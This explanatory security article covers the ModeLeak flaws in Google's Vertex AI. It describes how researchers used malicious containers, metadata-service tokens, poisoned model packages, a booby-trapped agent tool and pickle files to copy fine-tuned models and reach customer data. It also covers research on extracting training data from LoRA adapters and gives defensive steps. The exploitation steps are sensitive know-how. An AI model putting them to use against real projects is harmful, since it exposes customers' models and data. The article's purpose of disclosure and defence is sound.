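# ModeLeak: the Vertex AI flaws that let attackers copy fine-tuned models

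## Where a customer's models sit in Vertex AI

ModeLeak is a pair of security flaws in Vertex AI, the Google Cloud platform on which companies train, tune and run AI models. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* disclosed them on 12 November 2024. Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, the company's research group, wrote it, according to The Hacker News. One flaw let a training job reach all the data services in a customer's project. The other let a malicious model, once deployed, copy the other models deployed from that project, including the weights that customers had added by fine-tuning. Google had already put in fixes "to eliminate these specific issues", according to *ModeLeak*, but that wording doesn't show how much of the underlying design changed.

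Balassiano and Shaty worked in their own test environment, and Unit 42 describes no theft from a real customer. One screenshot shows a model evaluation created on 8 December 2023, so part of the test set-up existed eleven months before publication. But Unit 42 doesn't say when it told Google or when the fixes took effect, so an outsider can't work out how long the flaws stayed open after their discovery.

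Google introduced Vertex AI in May 2021 and renamed it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026. Two Google Cloud executives, Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026), announced the change on 22 April in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*. They called the new platform "the evolution of Vertex AI" and said Google would deliver all Vertex AI services exclusively through it. Google Cloud was still describing the move as a transition in May, but the new name was in routine use by 23 November, the date of an entry in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Most settings are now listed under the new name, although the permissions still begin with `aiplatform` and some role descriptions refer to Vertex AI.

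### The customer's project and Google's projects

A Google Cloud project holds a customer's resources and the permissions on them. A company that uses Vertex AI keeps its training data and its list of models in its own project, which Unit 42 calls the source project. Much of the computing happens in tenant projects, which Google Cloud's *Managing Tenant Projects* defines as projects that host a managed service's resources for a single consumer of that service. Google owns the tenant projects for Vertex AI and runs them on the customer's behalf.

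Unit 42 drew the path of a tuned model as four steps across these projects, passing through three different tenant projects and returning once to the customer's own. Security at each step depends on who owns the project, whose code runs there, and which identity that code uses to request data.

### The tuning request

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does. Fine-tuning continues the training on a customer's own examples to adapt an existing model to a particular task or style. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer tuning one of Google's Gemini models names the new model, picks a base model and a region, and chooses the length of the training and a setting called the adapter size. The training set for Gemini 2.5 Flash can contain up to ten million text examples. Google Cloud stores the prepared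 data and the tuned model in the region where the job runs, though it may send the computation to other US or EU regions with available accelerators.

A person makes this request under their own account. The machines that carry it out use service accounts, which Google Cloud defines as accounts for an application or computing workload "rather than a person". Customers create some service accounts. Google Cloud creates and manages others, called service agents, so that its services can access a customer's resources.

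In Unit 42's diagram, the request starts a pipeline job, an automated sequence of steps, in a tenant project dedicated to that one customer project. The customer supplies data and settings for a Gemini tuning run but no program, so the code at this stage is presumably all Google's. Unit 42 does not name the identity the pipeline job runs under. Google Cloud says only that the platform generally acts through one of several service accounts that Google creates and manages for the customer's project.

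### The training job

The pipeline passes the training to a custom job, which runs in a second tenant project. A custom job is training code that Vertex AI runs on Google's machines. The customer supplies that code, except when using Google's ready-made tuning service. According to Google Cloud's *Create a serverless training job* (which uses the current name for a custom job), the customer provides either a Python program or a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The customer specifies the image, machine type and number of copies, and Vertex AI starts them. The image can come from Google's own registry or from Docker Hub, a public registry.

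Google's ready-made tuning uses the same training service. According to Google Cloud's white paper *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), which describes the design as of July 2023, machines in the tenant project load the base model's weights and the customer's examples. The job leaves the base weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which is useful only with its base model. It saves the adapter to the customer's own bucket (a named store of files in Google's Cloud Storage service) in the tenant project. Google deletes the temporary copies made during training within 30 days.

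By default, the customer's own program in a custom training job runs in a container under the identity of the project's Custom Code Service Agent, as Google Cloud confirms. This is strange because Google Cloud generally tells customers that they can't access service agents directly, and it doesn't let them attach one to an ordinary rented machine.

A program can use its machine's identity through the metadata service, an internal address on every Google Cloud machine. Google Cloud explains that code running on the machine can ask this service for an access token, a temporary credential for the machine's identity. Training code may legitimately request a token to fetch its data, but the token gives access to everything the identity can reach, including what the job doesn't need. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* now describes the permission to create custom jobs as "highly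 privileged", in effect editor-level access to services such as Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The ModeLeak attack on training jobs started from that one permission.

### Why an adapter is quick to copy

Stealing a large language model means moving a great deal of data. An adapter is much smaller, and some arithmetic shows by how much. The dimensions here are illustrative and don't describe any particular Google model.

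Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of making adapters, leaves a model's weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, then B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so it can be added to W, but the adapter file needs to store only B and A. That takes 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 in W. For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, the fraction is 2r/d, so doubling the rank doubles the file size.

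At two bytes per number, W takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about 131 kilobytes. A model with 200 such matrices would need 6.7 gigabytes for the matrices and 26 megabytes for the adapter. An attacker can copy the adapter over an ordinary connection in seconds, and a transfer of that size is easy to miss among normal traffic.

Customers tuning open models such as Llama 3.1 can choose LoRA. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists it by name alongside full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight and so produces a complete new set. It is less clear whether Gemini tuning uses LoRA. Google Cloud lists the permitted adapter sizes as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These look very much like LoRA ranks, but Google doesn't confirm that they are. It also doesn't publish the dimensions of Gemini's matrices,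 so the figure of 1/256 shouldn't be applied to a tuned Gemini model.

The way Google serves its adapters is better evidence that they are small. In the design that Google Cloud described in 2023, the platform sends the adapter weights to the base model along with the user's prompt, and the added delay is "typically negligible" compared with the time the model takes to answer. Caching helps reduce the delay, but sending the weights with each request would still be impractical if they were anywhere near the size of a large language model.

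### The registry entry

After training, the next step takes place back in the customer's project. Google Cloud's *Create training pipelines* describes a pipeline that launches a custom job and then uploads the resulting model to Vertex AI, where it appears in the Model Registry. The registry lists every model the customer has trained on the platform or imported, and the customer can evaluate, deploy and, for some models, export them from there. Registering a model does not in itself run it, and Unit 42 names no separate identity for this step.

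Unit 42 exported a conventional machine-learning model, of the kind a company might train to spot fraud, and got a folder of files. Some held the model's structure and all its weights. Another, `environment.json`, named the container image that Vertex AI should start to run the model. A customer who imports a model package from a public repository therefore also imports an instruction about which program to run. The attack on deployed models depended on that instruction.

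The console's export button was greyed out for tuned large language models. The customer could see the model in its own registry and use it, but could not download the weights through the console. The adapter file was stored in Google's tenant project. Disabling export probably protected against a careless or dishonest employee copying the model through the console, but it did not stop software that could read the tenant project's storage from copying the file.

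### The deployed model

To use a model, the customer deploys it to an endpoint, an address where applications send requests. The endpoint belongs to the customer's project, but the machines behind it are in a third tenant project, where models were copied in ModeLeak.

The tenant project runs a container that serves predictions, either one that Google has prepared or one that the customer supplies. These containers run on Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that share the work of running containers. Unit 42 counted three clusters in the prediction tenant project of its test environment. Each new deployment also left a copy of its container image in a dedicated repository inside the tenant project, and the model files went into Cloud Storage buckets there. Deployment therefore creates more copies of a model, which don't appear in the customer's own list of buckets.

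In the 2023 design for tuned language models, Google Cloud copied the finished adapter to a bucket in the prediction tenant project. For each request, the platform loaded the adapter from that bucket and sent it with the prompt to a separate service, which already had the base model's weights in memory. The service used the adapter only for that answer and did not store the request or change the base model. Someone who copied the bucket would get the customer's adapter but not Google's base model.

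By default, prediction containers run under yet another identity, a Google-managed service account that Google Cloud distinguishes from the platform's service agents. Unit 42 found that the account is named `custom-online-prediction`. According to Google's 2026 documentation, it can read the model files that Vertex AI makes available to the container, and customers should not rely on it for anything else. Customers can't change its permissions, so if Google has granted it too many, their remaining option is to specify a different service account when deploying the model.

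Each tenant project serves a single customer project, which separates customers from one another. In the 2023 white paper, Google Cloud promised customers sole use of their adapters. It also required its staff to give a business reason, which it logged, before entering a tenant project. The white paper describes no barrier between models that belong to the same customer. In Unit 42's test, models that different teams had deployed from one customer project were in the same tenant project, and the default prediction account could read them all.

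## How the two attacks worked and what they took

Both attacks began with a container image that the researchers had built, which ran as a training job in one attack and as a deployed model in the other. Vertex AI started the image under a Google-managed identity, and the researchers used that identity to reach resources the task didn't need.

### From a training job to the customer's data

The first attack needed a single permission, `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, which lets a user supply the container image for a training job. Unit 42 built an image that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the container out to the attacker's computer that lets the attacker run commands inside the container. The platform was working as designed up to this point.

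The container ran in a tenant project as the Custom Code Service Agent, and the shell let the team request that agent's credential from the metadata service. The credential also worked outside the tenant project. In the customer project, the team could use it to list every service account, access all BigQuery tables, and create, read, write and delete storage buckets.

Unit 42's list of the agent's permissions includes `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken`, which lets its holder obtain a credential for another service account. Unit 42 doesn't report using it or say which accounts it covered. If it applied across the customer project, an attacker could have moved from the agent to any account there with more privileges.

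Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy, in which a program that acts for other people uses its own authority for someone who isn't entitled to it. Suppose an analyst may create custom jobs but may not open the bucket that holds patient records. If she requests the records directly, Cloud Storage checks her permissions and refuses. If she submits a job that requests them, Vertex AI checks that she may create jobs, and Cloud Storage checks that the service agent may read the bucket. Both checks pass, and she gets the records because neither service checks whether she may read the bucket.

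Unit 42 calls the flaw a "classic privilege escalation", which describes the result more than the cause. The flaw was also worse than a textbook confused-deputy flaw, in which the privileged program makes the request itself and an attacker can only misdirect it. In Vertex AI, the customer's code could obtain the agent's credential and then make any request that the agent's permissions covered.

A script that configures the same machine at start-up contained details of Google's internal image repositories. The team used those details to download images that its original account had no permission to read. Google grants access to these images one repository at a time, and Unit 42 wrote that it therefore "could not understand the extent of the vulnerability". Unit 42 also doesn't describe what the images contained, so an outsider can't judge whether this was a minor leak or the most serious part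 of the finding.

### From a deployed model to its neighbours

For the second attack, the team exported an ordinary machine-learning model, edited the package to name a malicious serving image, then imported the altered package into the Model Registry and deployed it. Data scientists need permission to import and deploy models for their normal work, but the attacker needs neither permission. In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker uploads the poisoned model to a public repository, and an employee of the target company imports and deploys it.

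Once deployed, the team's code ran in the prediction tenant project as the prediction service account. That account couldn't read the project's access policy, so the researchers couldn't look up its permissions there. But it could submit permission names to Google Cloud and get back the ones it held, which showed that their access was read-only. They then followed two routes, one through the Kubernetes clusters and one through the storage buckets.

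The account could list the tenant project's three clusters and fetch credentials for them. Those credentials worked inside Kubernetes because Google had linked the account to identities there. The team could now list the running containers, but its attempts to create, delete, update or run anything failed. The list gave the name and location of each container's image. At first the team saw only two versions of its own malicious image. Then it switched to another cluster, found the image of a prediction server, and searched for the same name on the remaining cluster, where it found two more. Other teams had deployed all three images.

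The researchers couldn't start new containers, and the one they were using had no connection to Docker, the usual tool for downloading images. They instead used a lighter tool with the token of the prediction service account, which could read the tenant project's image repository. Unit 42 found that it could download the images of every deployed model in the project. The researchers had located the images with the cluster credentials but copied them with the account's token, so removing the cluster access alone would probably not have stopped someone who already knew an image's name.

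The storage route was shorter and yielded more. The account had viewer permission on the tenant project's buckets, so the team listed the buckets and copied their contents without needing cluster credentials. The buckets held the files of every machine-learning model deployed to an endpoint from the customer project, as well as the adapters of tuned language models. One adapter file was named `adapter.txt`, although it contained weights and no readable text. The export button in the console was greyed out, but this did not prevent the copying.

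The bucket paths contained the ID numbers of deployed models. Unit 42 matched one of these to an endpoint, then to a model ID, and finally to an entry in the customer project's registry. The researchers owned that project, so they could look up these details regardless of the prediction service account's permissions. A real intruder might have had only numbered files and no easy way to tell the company's fraud detector from an abandoned experiment.

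### What the attacks did not do

The second attack copied other models and left the originals unchanged, because its access was read-only, as SC Media correctly reported. Techzine's *Vertex AI vulnerabilities left Google customers exposed* wrongly reported that the flaws made it possible to access customers' language models and "replace them with malicious variants". Unit 42 reported no such replacement, but its description of a "model-to-model" infection may have caused the mistake, since it sounds as if the poisoned model alters the others.

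Tampering was a more realistic danger with the first flaw. The Custom Code Service Agent could write to and delete the customer's storage buckets, so an attacker could presumably have overwritten training data or saved model files. Unit 42 doesn't report trying this. If an untrusted user could create custom jobs, anyone assessing an old exposure should look for altered files as well as stolen ones.

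The two flaws allowed separate attacks, rather than two stages of one. The second needed no custom training job and no credential from the first, and it used a different identity in a different tenant project. Fixing one flaw would have left the other open. The first attack reached the customer's own buckets, which hold the training data, but Unit 42 doesn't report getting any training data through the second.

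Unit 42 doesn't report obtaining Google's base models either. Google Cloud's 2023 design kept them in a separate service at prediction time, though machines in a tenant project loaded them during tuning. But Unit 42's custom job ran the team's own code, and nothing in its account suggests that the job could access base weights. Without those weights, a thief is limited in what they can do with an adapter.

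### Running a stolen adapter

Unit 42 wrote that attackers who had the adapters "could replicate your custom tuning and optimizations". But they would also need the base model. In LoRA, a layer of the tuned model turns an input x into (W + BA)x, where W belongs to the base model and BA to the adapter. An attacker who has only B and A can calculate BAx, but has no Wx to add it to. The attacker also lacks realistic values of x, because the inputs to each layer come from the base model too.

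How much this protects customers depends on what kind of model they tuned. It doesn't protect conventional models, such as a fraud detector, because the copied files contain the whole model. An adapter for an open model such as Llama 3.1 is nearly as exposed, because anyone can download the base model, add the adapter and run the customer's tuned model. Unit 42's claim therefore holds in full for these adapters.

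Google hasn't published Gemini's weights, so a thief with a Gemini adapter would have to get Google's service to load it. Google Cloud has promised customers sole use of their adapters. Unit 42 doesn't describe bypassing this restriction or name the base model behind the adapter it copied, so its claim about replication is unproven for closed models.

A thief who lacks the adapter's base model cannot solve the problem by moving the adapter to a model they do have. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to transfer an adapter between language models without any training data. The method finds the main directions in the weight matrices of both base models, aligns them, and projects the adapter's correction from one to the other. That requires the original base weights, which the thief of a Gemini adapter doesn't have. The results were also erratic. On one science-question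 test, the transferred adapter raised a Gemma model's accuracy by 5.26%, more than direct training did. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the transferred adapter improved a Llama model by only 0.18%, compared with 7.69% for direct training.

### Recovering the training data

Unit 42 also warned that stolen adapters could expose sensitive information from the tuning data. This risk is separate from the loss of the model, since a thief might want only the customer's records.

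An adapter has room for them. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memorization. They estimated that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes of data. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model they measured had 1.5 billion parameters.

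In their second experiment, which is closer to a real leak, Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each worth 26.4 bits of information, in the training records for an ordinary question-answering task. After supervised fine-tuning, the adapter had stored on average 4.5 bits of a number that appeared in one record, 18.9 bits if it appeared in four, and 23.8 bits if it appeared in sixteen. Knowing 18.9 bits is like narrowing about 90 million possible numbers down to 180. So a customer ID that recurs through a training set is at much greater risk than one that appears once. But the experiment did not measure how much an attacker could extract, and the researchers measured what the adapter stored by running it on its base model.

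Most published methods for extracting such information also need the base model. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular record had been in the fine-tuning data. A tuned model tends to predict its training records unusually well, but some text is easy for any model to predict, so the attack compares the tuned model's score on a record with the base model's. Against a Llama 2 model tuned on medical exam questions, a random training record outscored a random outside record 77.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.775), where guessing would give 50%. The attack can only test records the attacker already has, so it can't reveal unknown ones.

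Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered content without knowing what to look for. They gave a model almost empty openings, such as the single word "The", and let it continue. At each step they boosted the words that the tuned model found more likely than the base model did:

score = (1 + β) log p(tuned) − β log p(base)

Here p is the probability that each model gives to a possible next word, and β sets how strongly to amplify the difference. The test covered 20 models that had learned sets of false facts from synthetic documents. For 16 of them, the average grade met the standard for recovering at least two specific details word for word. The method also recovered mentions of Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert repeatedly invented by the AI that wrote the training documents. This is worrying for customers because nobody had meant to teach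 the models about her. However, each model had trained on one narrow subject, and a company's more varied records would probably be harder to extract. The method needs only the two models' output probabilities, so an attacker who can get those does not need to steal the adapter to use it.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) worked directly from the weights in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They used the difference between the tuned and base models to search public text for passages that would move the base model towards the tuned one in training. A model retrained on 1,000 of these passages sorted news stories with 80% accuracy, compared with about 66% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. A thief could use this method to build a fair substitute for a private training set without recovering any of the original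 data.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. For the small language model BERT, their estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category, compared with 15.4 when assuming equal shares. A thief with a LoRA adapter already has the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights, which is BA, the product of the adapter's two matrices. But both methods also need the base weights to calculate how each candidate text would change the model.

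An attacker with only the adapter can do much less. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads adapter weights without running the base model. It first converts each adapter to a standard form, because infinitely many pairs of B and A give the same product. For image-generator adapters trained on photographs of faces, it identified attributes of the people shown with an AUC of 0.90. For language-model adapters trained on text expressing different emotions, its AUC was only 0.61. The classifier also had to be trained on a large collection of labelled adapters, which an attacker would struggle to assemble for Gemini if Google doesn't let customers export the adapter files.

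Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, compared the two situations by trying to tell which of five subject areas an adapter's training data came from: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text or creative writing. Statistics from the weights gave the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the study covered only 36 adapters from 18 datasets, and the more cautious of its two error estimates doesn't rule out that the 42% was due to chance. When Rane could run the tuned model and read its replies to bland prompts, accuracy rose to 64%. The weight statistics were fairly crude, and Rane thinks better ones would probably find more.

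On current evidence, someone who copied a Gemini adapter in 2024 could at most roughly guess its subject. That protection depends on Google keeping the base weights secret, which the customer can't control. The copied file doesn't expire, so if the matching base model ever leaked or Google released it, the thief could run the adapter and try every method described here.

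## Checking whether Google's fixes closed the gaps

Unit 42 reported that Google had fixed both flaws but didn't describe either fix, and Google's security bulletins don't mention them. The best evidence comes from researchers who took credentials from the same two identities in 2026 and recorded what they could reach.

### What Google has published

Google announces security problems in bulletins, usually with a CVE number, a public identifier for a flaw. On 30 October 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* page for Vertex AI had no entry for ModeLeak, and nothing dated between October 2023 and February 2026. Google Cloud's separate page for generative AI had no entry for ModeLeak in January 2026, and Google Cloud had added nothing newer by September. The list for all Google Cloud products has no entries between 17 October and 25 November 2024, the weeks around Unit 42's disclosure.

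There may be an innocent explanation. Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* that in November 2024 Google Cloud announced it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its products even when customers had nothing to install. The policy applied only from then on, and Google had fixed ModeLeak by 12 November, perhaps before the policy began. Google may also have rated the flaws below critical. That explanation is weaker, because on 6 December 2024 Google Cloud published a bulletin and a CVE number, CVE-2024-12236, for a different Vertex AI flaw that it rated only medium and that required no action from customers.

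In October 2024, a month before the disclosure, Google Cloud called it vital for AI developers to "normalize sharing AI security research". Google fell well short of that by leaving another company to announce the fixes, without details.

### The training identity

In the first ModeLeak attack, anyone who could create a custom job could take the credential of the Custom Code Service Agent. In January 2026, two researchers at the security company XM Cyber showed that a user with much weaker permissions could get the same credential (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026, *Double Agent*). They examined Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads machine-learning work across a cluster of machines. When a customer creates a cluster, Vertex AI attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node, the machine that coordinates the others.

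The attacker in the test needed only the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, and a project that already had a Ray cluster. The cluster's page in the Google Cloud console showed the attacker a link to an interactive shell on the head node. Clicking it opened a command line with root privileges, which give full control of the machine. From there, the attacker could request the agent's token from the metadata service. The attack required no malicious container image or reverse shell.

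With the token, a "viewer" could read and write storage buckets, BigQuery data and logs. The agent's role also included permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts, but Shparaga and Hasson found that they couldn't use that permission because the token's scope excluded identity operations. A token's scope limits the Google services it can be used with, whatever permissions the identity behind it has.

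In 2024, Unit 42 listed the same permission among those the agent had, but reported no use of it. A scope limit may already have blocked it then, or Google may have added the limit as part of its fix, and neither company has said which.

Google told the XM Cyber researchers that the services were "working as intended", though it forwarded their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Shparaga and Hasson warned customers not to count on a patch.

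The Ray result doesn't prove that the first fix failed, because Shparaga and Hasson didn't repeat the custom-job attack. Google may have blocked that route in 2024 and left the one through Ray open. But the agent still had broad access to customers' data by default, and a customer's own users could still take its token. Google's current warning that the permission to create custom jobs is "highly privileged" also suggests that the risk remains. Anyone assessing a project today should assume that a user who can create custom jobs can read and alter the project's stored data.

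The Ray route is also harder for an administrator to anticipate. Someone who has read the documentation will be careful about who can create jobs, but few people reviewing a list of permissions would expect that a viewer could overwrite training data.

### The same pattern in AI agents

Shparaga and Hasson found a similar weakness in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. These are programs in which a language model can call tools, such as a search function or a calculator. Customers write the tools, so Agent Engine has to run customers' code. Like a custom job, it runs that code under an identity that Google manages, by default the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

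The researchers hid a reverse shell in a currency-conversion tool and installed it by updating an existing agent. They needed permission to update agents but none for the customer's storage, because Vertex AI accepted code from a public bucket in any account. The shell opened when someone's request triggered the tool. The credential they took from the machine gave access to every chat session, the agents' stored memories and the contents of storage buckets.

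Unit 42's *Double Agents* has almost the same title but describes separate work. The OECD's AI incident monitor dates it to 31 March 2026, in *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). Unit 42 built an agent whose tool returned the service agent's credential whenever anyone called it. That credential could read every storage bucket in the customer project. The two companies got in by different methods but listed the same four storage permissions, so a quirk of one test environment is unlikely to explain them.

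Unit 42 also used the credential to download container images from Google's private repositories, including images at the core of the agent service, and to list other restricted images it hadn't known about. An ordinary account couldn't open these repositories. The 2024 training attack had exposed restricted Google images too. So even if Google closed that leak, customers' code could still take over a Vertex AI identity that had access to Google's internal software. Google assured Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering production images. An attacker could therefore study Google's software for weaknesses but couldn't use this access to plant code in other customers' agents.

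This token's scopes were much broader than the Ray token's. They covered Google Workspace services such as Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't edit the scopes. The agent had no permissions on Workspace data by default, so Unit 42 didn't get into anyone's email. But if an administrator later granted such permissions, the scopes would not stop someone who stole the token from using them.

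Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and agents Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers run agents under their own service account. Unit 42 notes that its sample code may no longer work because Google has since changed the deployment process. However, it doesn't report any reduction in the default agent's permissions, and the new process could break the sample code without changing what the agent can access.

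### The prediction identity

The evidence on the second ModeLeak flaw is more direct, because Unit 42 again took a credential from the same prediction service account. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), published on 16 June, describes an attack that began outside the victim's project. The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project to work from and the ID of the victim's project, which outsiders can often find.

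The attack exploited a flaw in Google's Python software development kit (SDK), the library that customers' programs use to communicate with Vertex AI. When a user uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the SDK generated a name from the project ID and the region, such as `my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1`. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could create that bucket first and open it to any Google Cloud user. The SDK checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket. The attack failed if the customer already had the default bucket in that region or had specified another one.

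The attacker then had to replace the model before Google's service agent read it. There was too little time to do this by hand, but a script could do it. In Hadad's test, an automatic function detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the file by 1.4 seconds. The service agent read it at 2.5 seconds.

The replacement file exploited pickle, a common Python format for saving models, which can run code when a program loads the file. When the victim deployed the model, the serving container loaded it, and the hidden code sent the container's credential to the attacker. The credential belonged to `custom-online-prediction`, the account from the 2024 attack. Its token had the broadest scope Google Cloud offers.

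The table compares what Unit 42 reported reaching through this account in *ModeLeak* and in *Pickle in the Middle*.

| Resource | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Files of other deployed models | Copied, including adapters | Read, including a complete TensorFlow model with its trained weights |
| Container images | Downloaded for every deployed model | Addresses of Google's internal images seen in logs; no download reported |
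| Kubernetes clusters | Listed, with credentials that allowed reading only | Names seen in logs |
| The customer's BigQuery data | No access reported | Names of datasets and tables, and lists of who can use each dataset |

The first row matters most to anyone protecting a model. More than a year after Google's fix, code inside one deployed model could still read another model's weights. The BigQuery access also matters because it extended from Google's tenant project into the customer's own project. Hadad describes this access as reconnaissance, since the attacker could see what data existed and which accounts could use it, but not the data itself.

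Hadad doesn't explain how this fits with the earlier fix. The fix may have been partial, removing the account's access to clusters and images but leaving the storage buckets readable. The table is consistent with that, though Hadad may not have tried everything the 2024 team did. Alternatively, the fix may have been complete until a later change to the platform undid it. Or Google may have blocked only a narrower route, such as copying adapters, which Hadad doesn't mention. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

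The result also conflicts with Google's documentation, which says that this account can read the model files that Vertex AI makes available to its container. A customer would naturally take that to mean the files of the model in that container. Hadad ran the test before Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google may have narrowed the account's access since the test, which could make the documentation accurate now, but Hadad doesn't report any such change.

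The fixes Hadad reports are in the SDK. On 31 March, Google released version 1.144.0, which adds a random value to the bucket name so that an attacker can't predict it. Version 1.148.0 followed on 15 April and checks who owns the bucket. Together they should stop an outsider from intercepting an upload, but neither changes what the prediction account can read once malicious code is running. An attacker could still run such code without intercepting an upload by tricking an employee into deploying a poisoned model from a public repository, as in the 2024 scenario.

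Unit 42 saw no real attacks using this method, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). But Google can't complete the repair alone, because the SDK runs wherever customers have installed it. The Hacker News notes that old copies may remain in notebooks, automated build jobs, training pipelines and production services.

The upload flaw is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-2473, another case of predictable bucket names in Vertex AI. Google Cloud assigns that number to a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, in versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. Hadad found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, which the Experiments flaw no longer affected.

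Google gave Hadad's report its highest severity rating, and customers had to update their software to be safe. Both are good reasons to publish a bulletin, yet Google Cloud had issued none for that flaw by 28 October 2026, more than six months after the second fix. The lack of a bulletin for ModeLeak is therefore weak evidence that Google considered it minor. A security team that relies on Google's bulletins can also miss a serious Vertex AI flaw.

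### The dispute over default permissions

Broad defaults are practical because a training job has to reach the customer's data, and Google can't know in advance which buckets and tables it will need. If the service agent can reach all of them, the job works at once, whereas with narrower permissions many new users would get an error before they had trained anything. Customers who want tighter control can run their deployed models and agents under their own service accounts. Google may have other reasons, since Shparaga and Hasson quote only its phrase "working as intended".

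Critics reply that customers face a risk they can't see. Shparaga and Hasson call service agents "invisible" identities that often get broad project access automatically. Unit 42 argues that such defaults violate the principle of least privilege, that each identity should get only the access its task requires. It also says that documenting a behaviour doesn't make its security consequences obvious. XM Cyber and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that look for risky access, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. But their test results are specific, and Google accepted Hadad's findings.

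Google has already changed similar behaviour in other products. Its Cloud Build service, which turns source code into finished software, used to fetch stored passwords and keys for some connections after checking only the service agent's permissions. In June 2026, Google Cloud announced that Cloud Build now also checks the permissions of the person making the request. It classed the old behaviour as a low-severity privilege escalation vulnerability. A month later it announced the same change to a related product, Developer Connect, and rated that flaw medium severity. In both cases, a feature can still use a powerful service agent without giving the agent's access to someone who lacks it.

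In Vertex AI, Google would have to make that check earlier, when the user launches the job or opens the shell. Cloud Build makes the request itself, so it can identify the user who asked for it, but in a custom job or on a Ray cluster, the customer's code sends its own requests with the agent's token.

Another Google product, Application Integration, now has a check of this kind. Google Cloud fixed a flaw that let users impersonate a service account, and since 15 October 2026 it has required anyone creating an integration to have permission to act as the account the integration runs under. Existing integrations are exempt, presumably to avoid breaking customers' work. A similar rule for custom jobs would also risk breaking existing work, because many jobs probably run for people who have never had that permission.

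Until Google makes such a change, its defence of the defaults depends on customers knowing when to override them. The warning about custom jobs gives customers a fair chance of knowing, but even a careful reader of the documentation would have expected the prediction account to have less access than Hadad found.

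## Protecting fine-tuned models in a Google Cloud project

Google controls the prediction service account and everything inside the tenant projects, so a customer can't fix either. But the customer decides who can run code in its project, which models run side by side, and which identity most of that code runs under. An inventory comes first because most of the later steps depend on it. The SDK update in step 5 takes little effort and can be done earlier.

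### 1. List the deployed models and who can run code

Both ModeLeak attacks needed someone to start a container by creating a training job or deploying a model. The inventory should therefore cover every deployed model and every person or service account that can do either.

Searching only for `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, the permission Unit 42 used, would miss other people who can run code as the Custom Code Service Agent. According to Google Cloud, hyperparameter tuning jobs (which repeat a training run with different settings) and custom training pipelines also run the customer's container as that agent by default, and each has its own `create` permission. Nobody has published a ModeLeak-style test of either route.

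For deployed models, the permissions to look for are `aiplatform.models.upload` and `aiplatform.endpoints.deploy`. `aiplatform.models.export` is also worth looking for, because its holder can export a conventional model from the registry without an attack.

Role names don't reliably show who has these powers. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* lists permission to create pipeline jobs under the Colab Enterprise User role, which is meant for people who work in Google's hosted notebooks. XM Cyber's researchers used a read-only role to take the training identity's token, so the inventory should also record any Ray clusters and who can view them.

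Google Cloud recommends replacing its predefined roles with custom ones that contain only the permissions a person needs. For example, an application that requests predictions can have `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` on a single endpoint without any control over that endpoint. Unit 42 advises letting "only a very few individuals" deploy to a project that holds sensitive or production models. These restrictions add administrative work and annoy some data scientists. The permissions also go out of date quickly, and they don't prevent a trusted person from deploying a poisoned model by mistake.

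### 2. Move untrusted models to a separate project

The second attack spread between models deployed from the same customer project. Suppose a company runs twelve models from one project, nine in production and three on trial. Malicious code in any one could read the other eleven. If the company moves the trial models to a second project, malicious code in one of them could read only the other two trial models.

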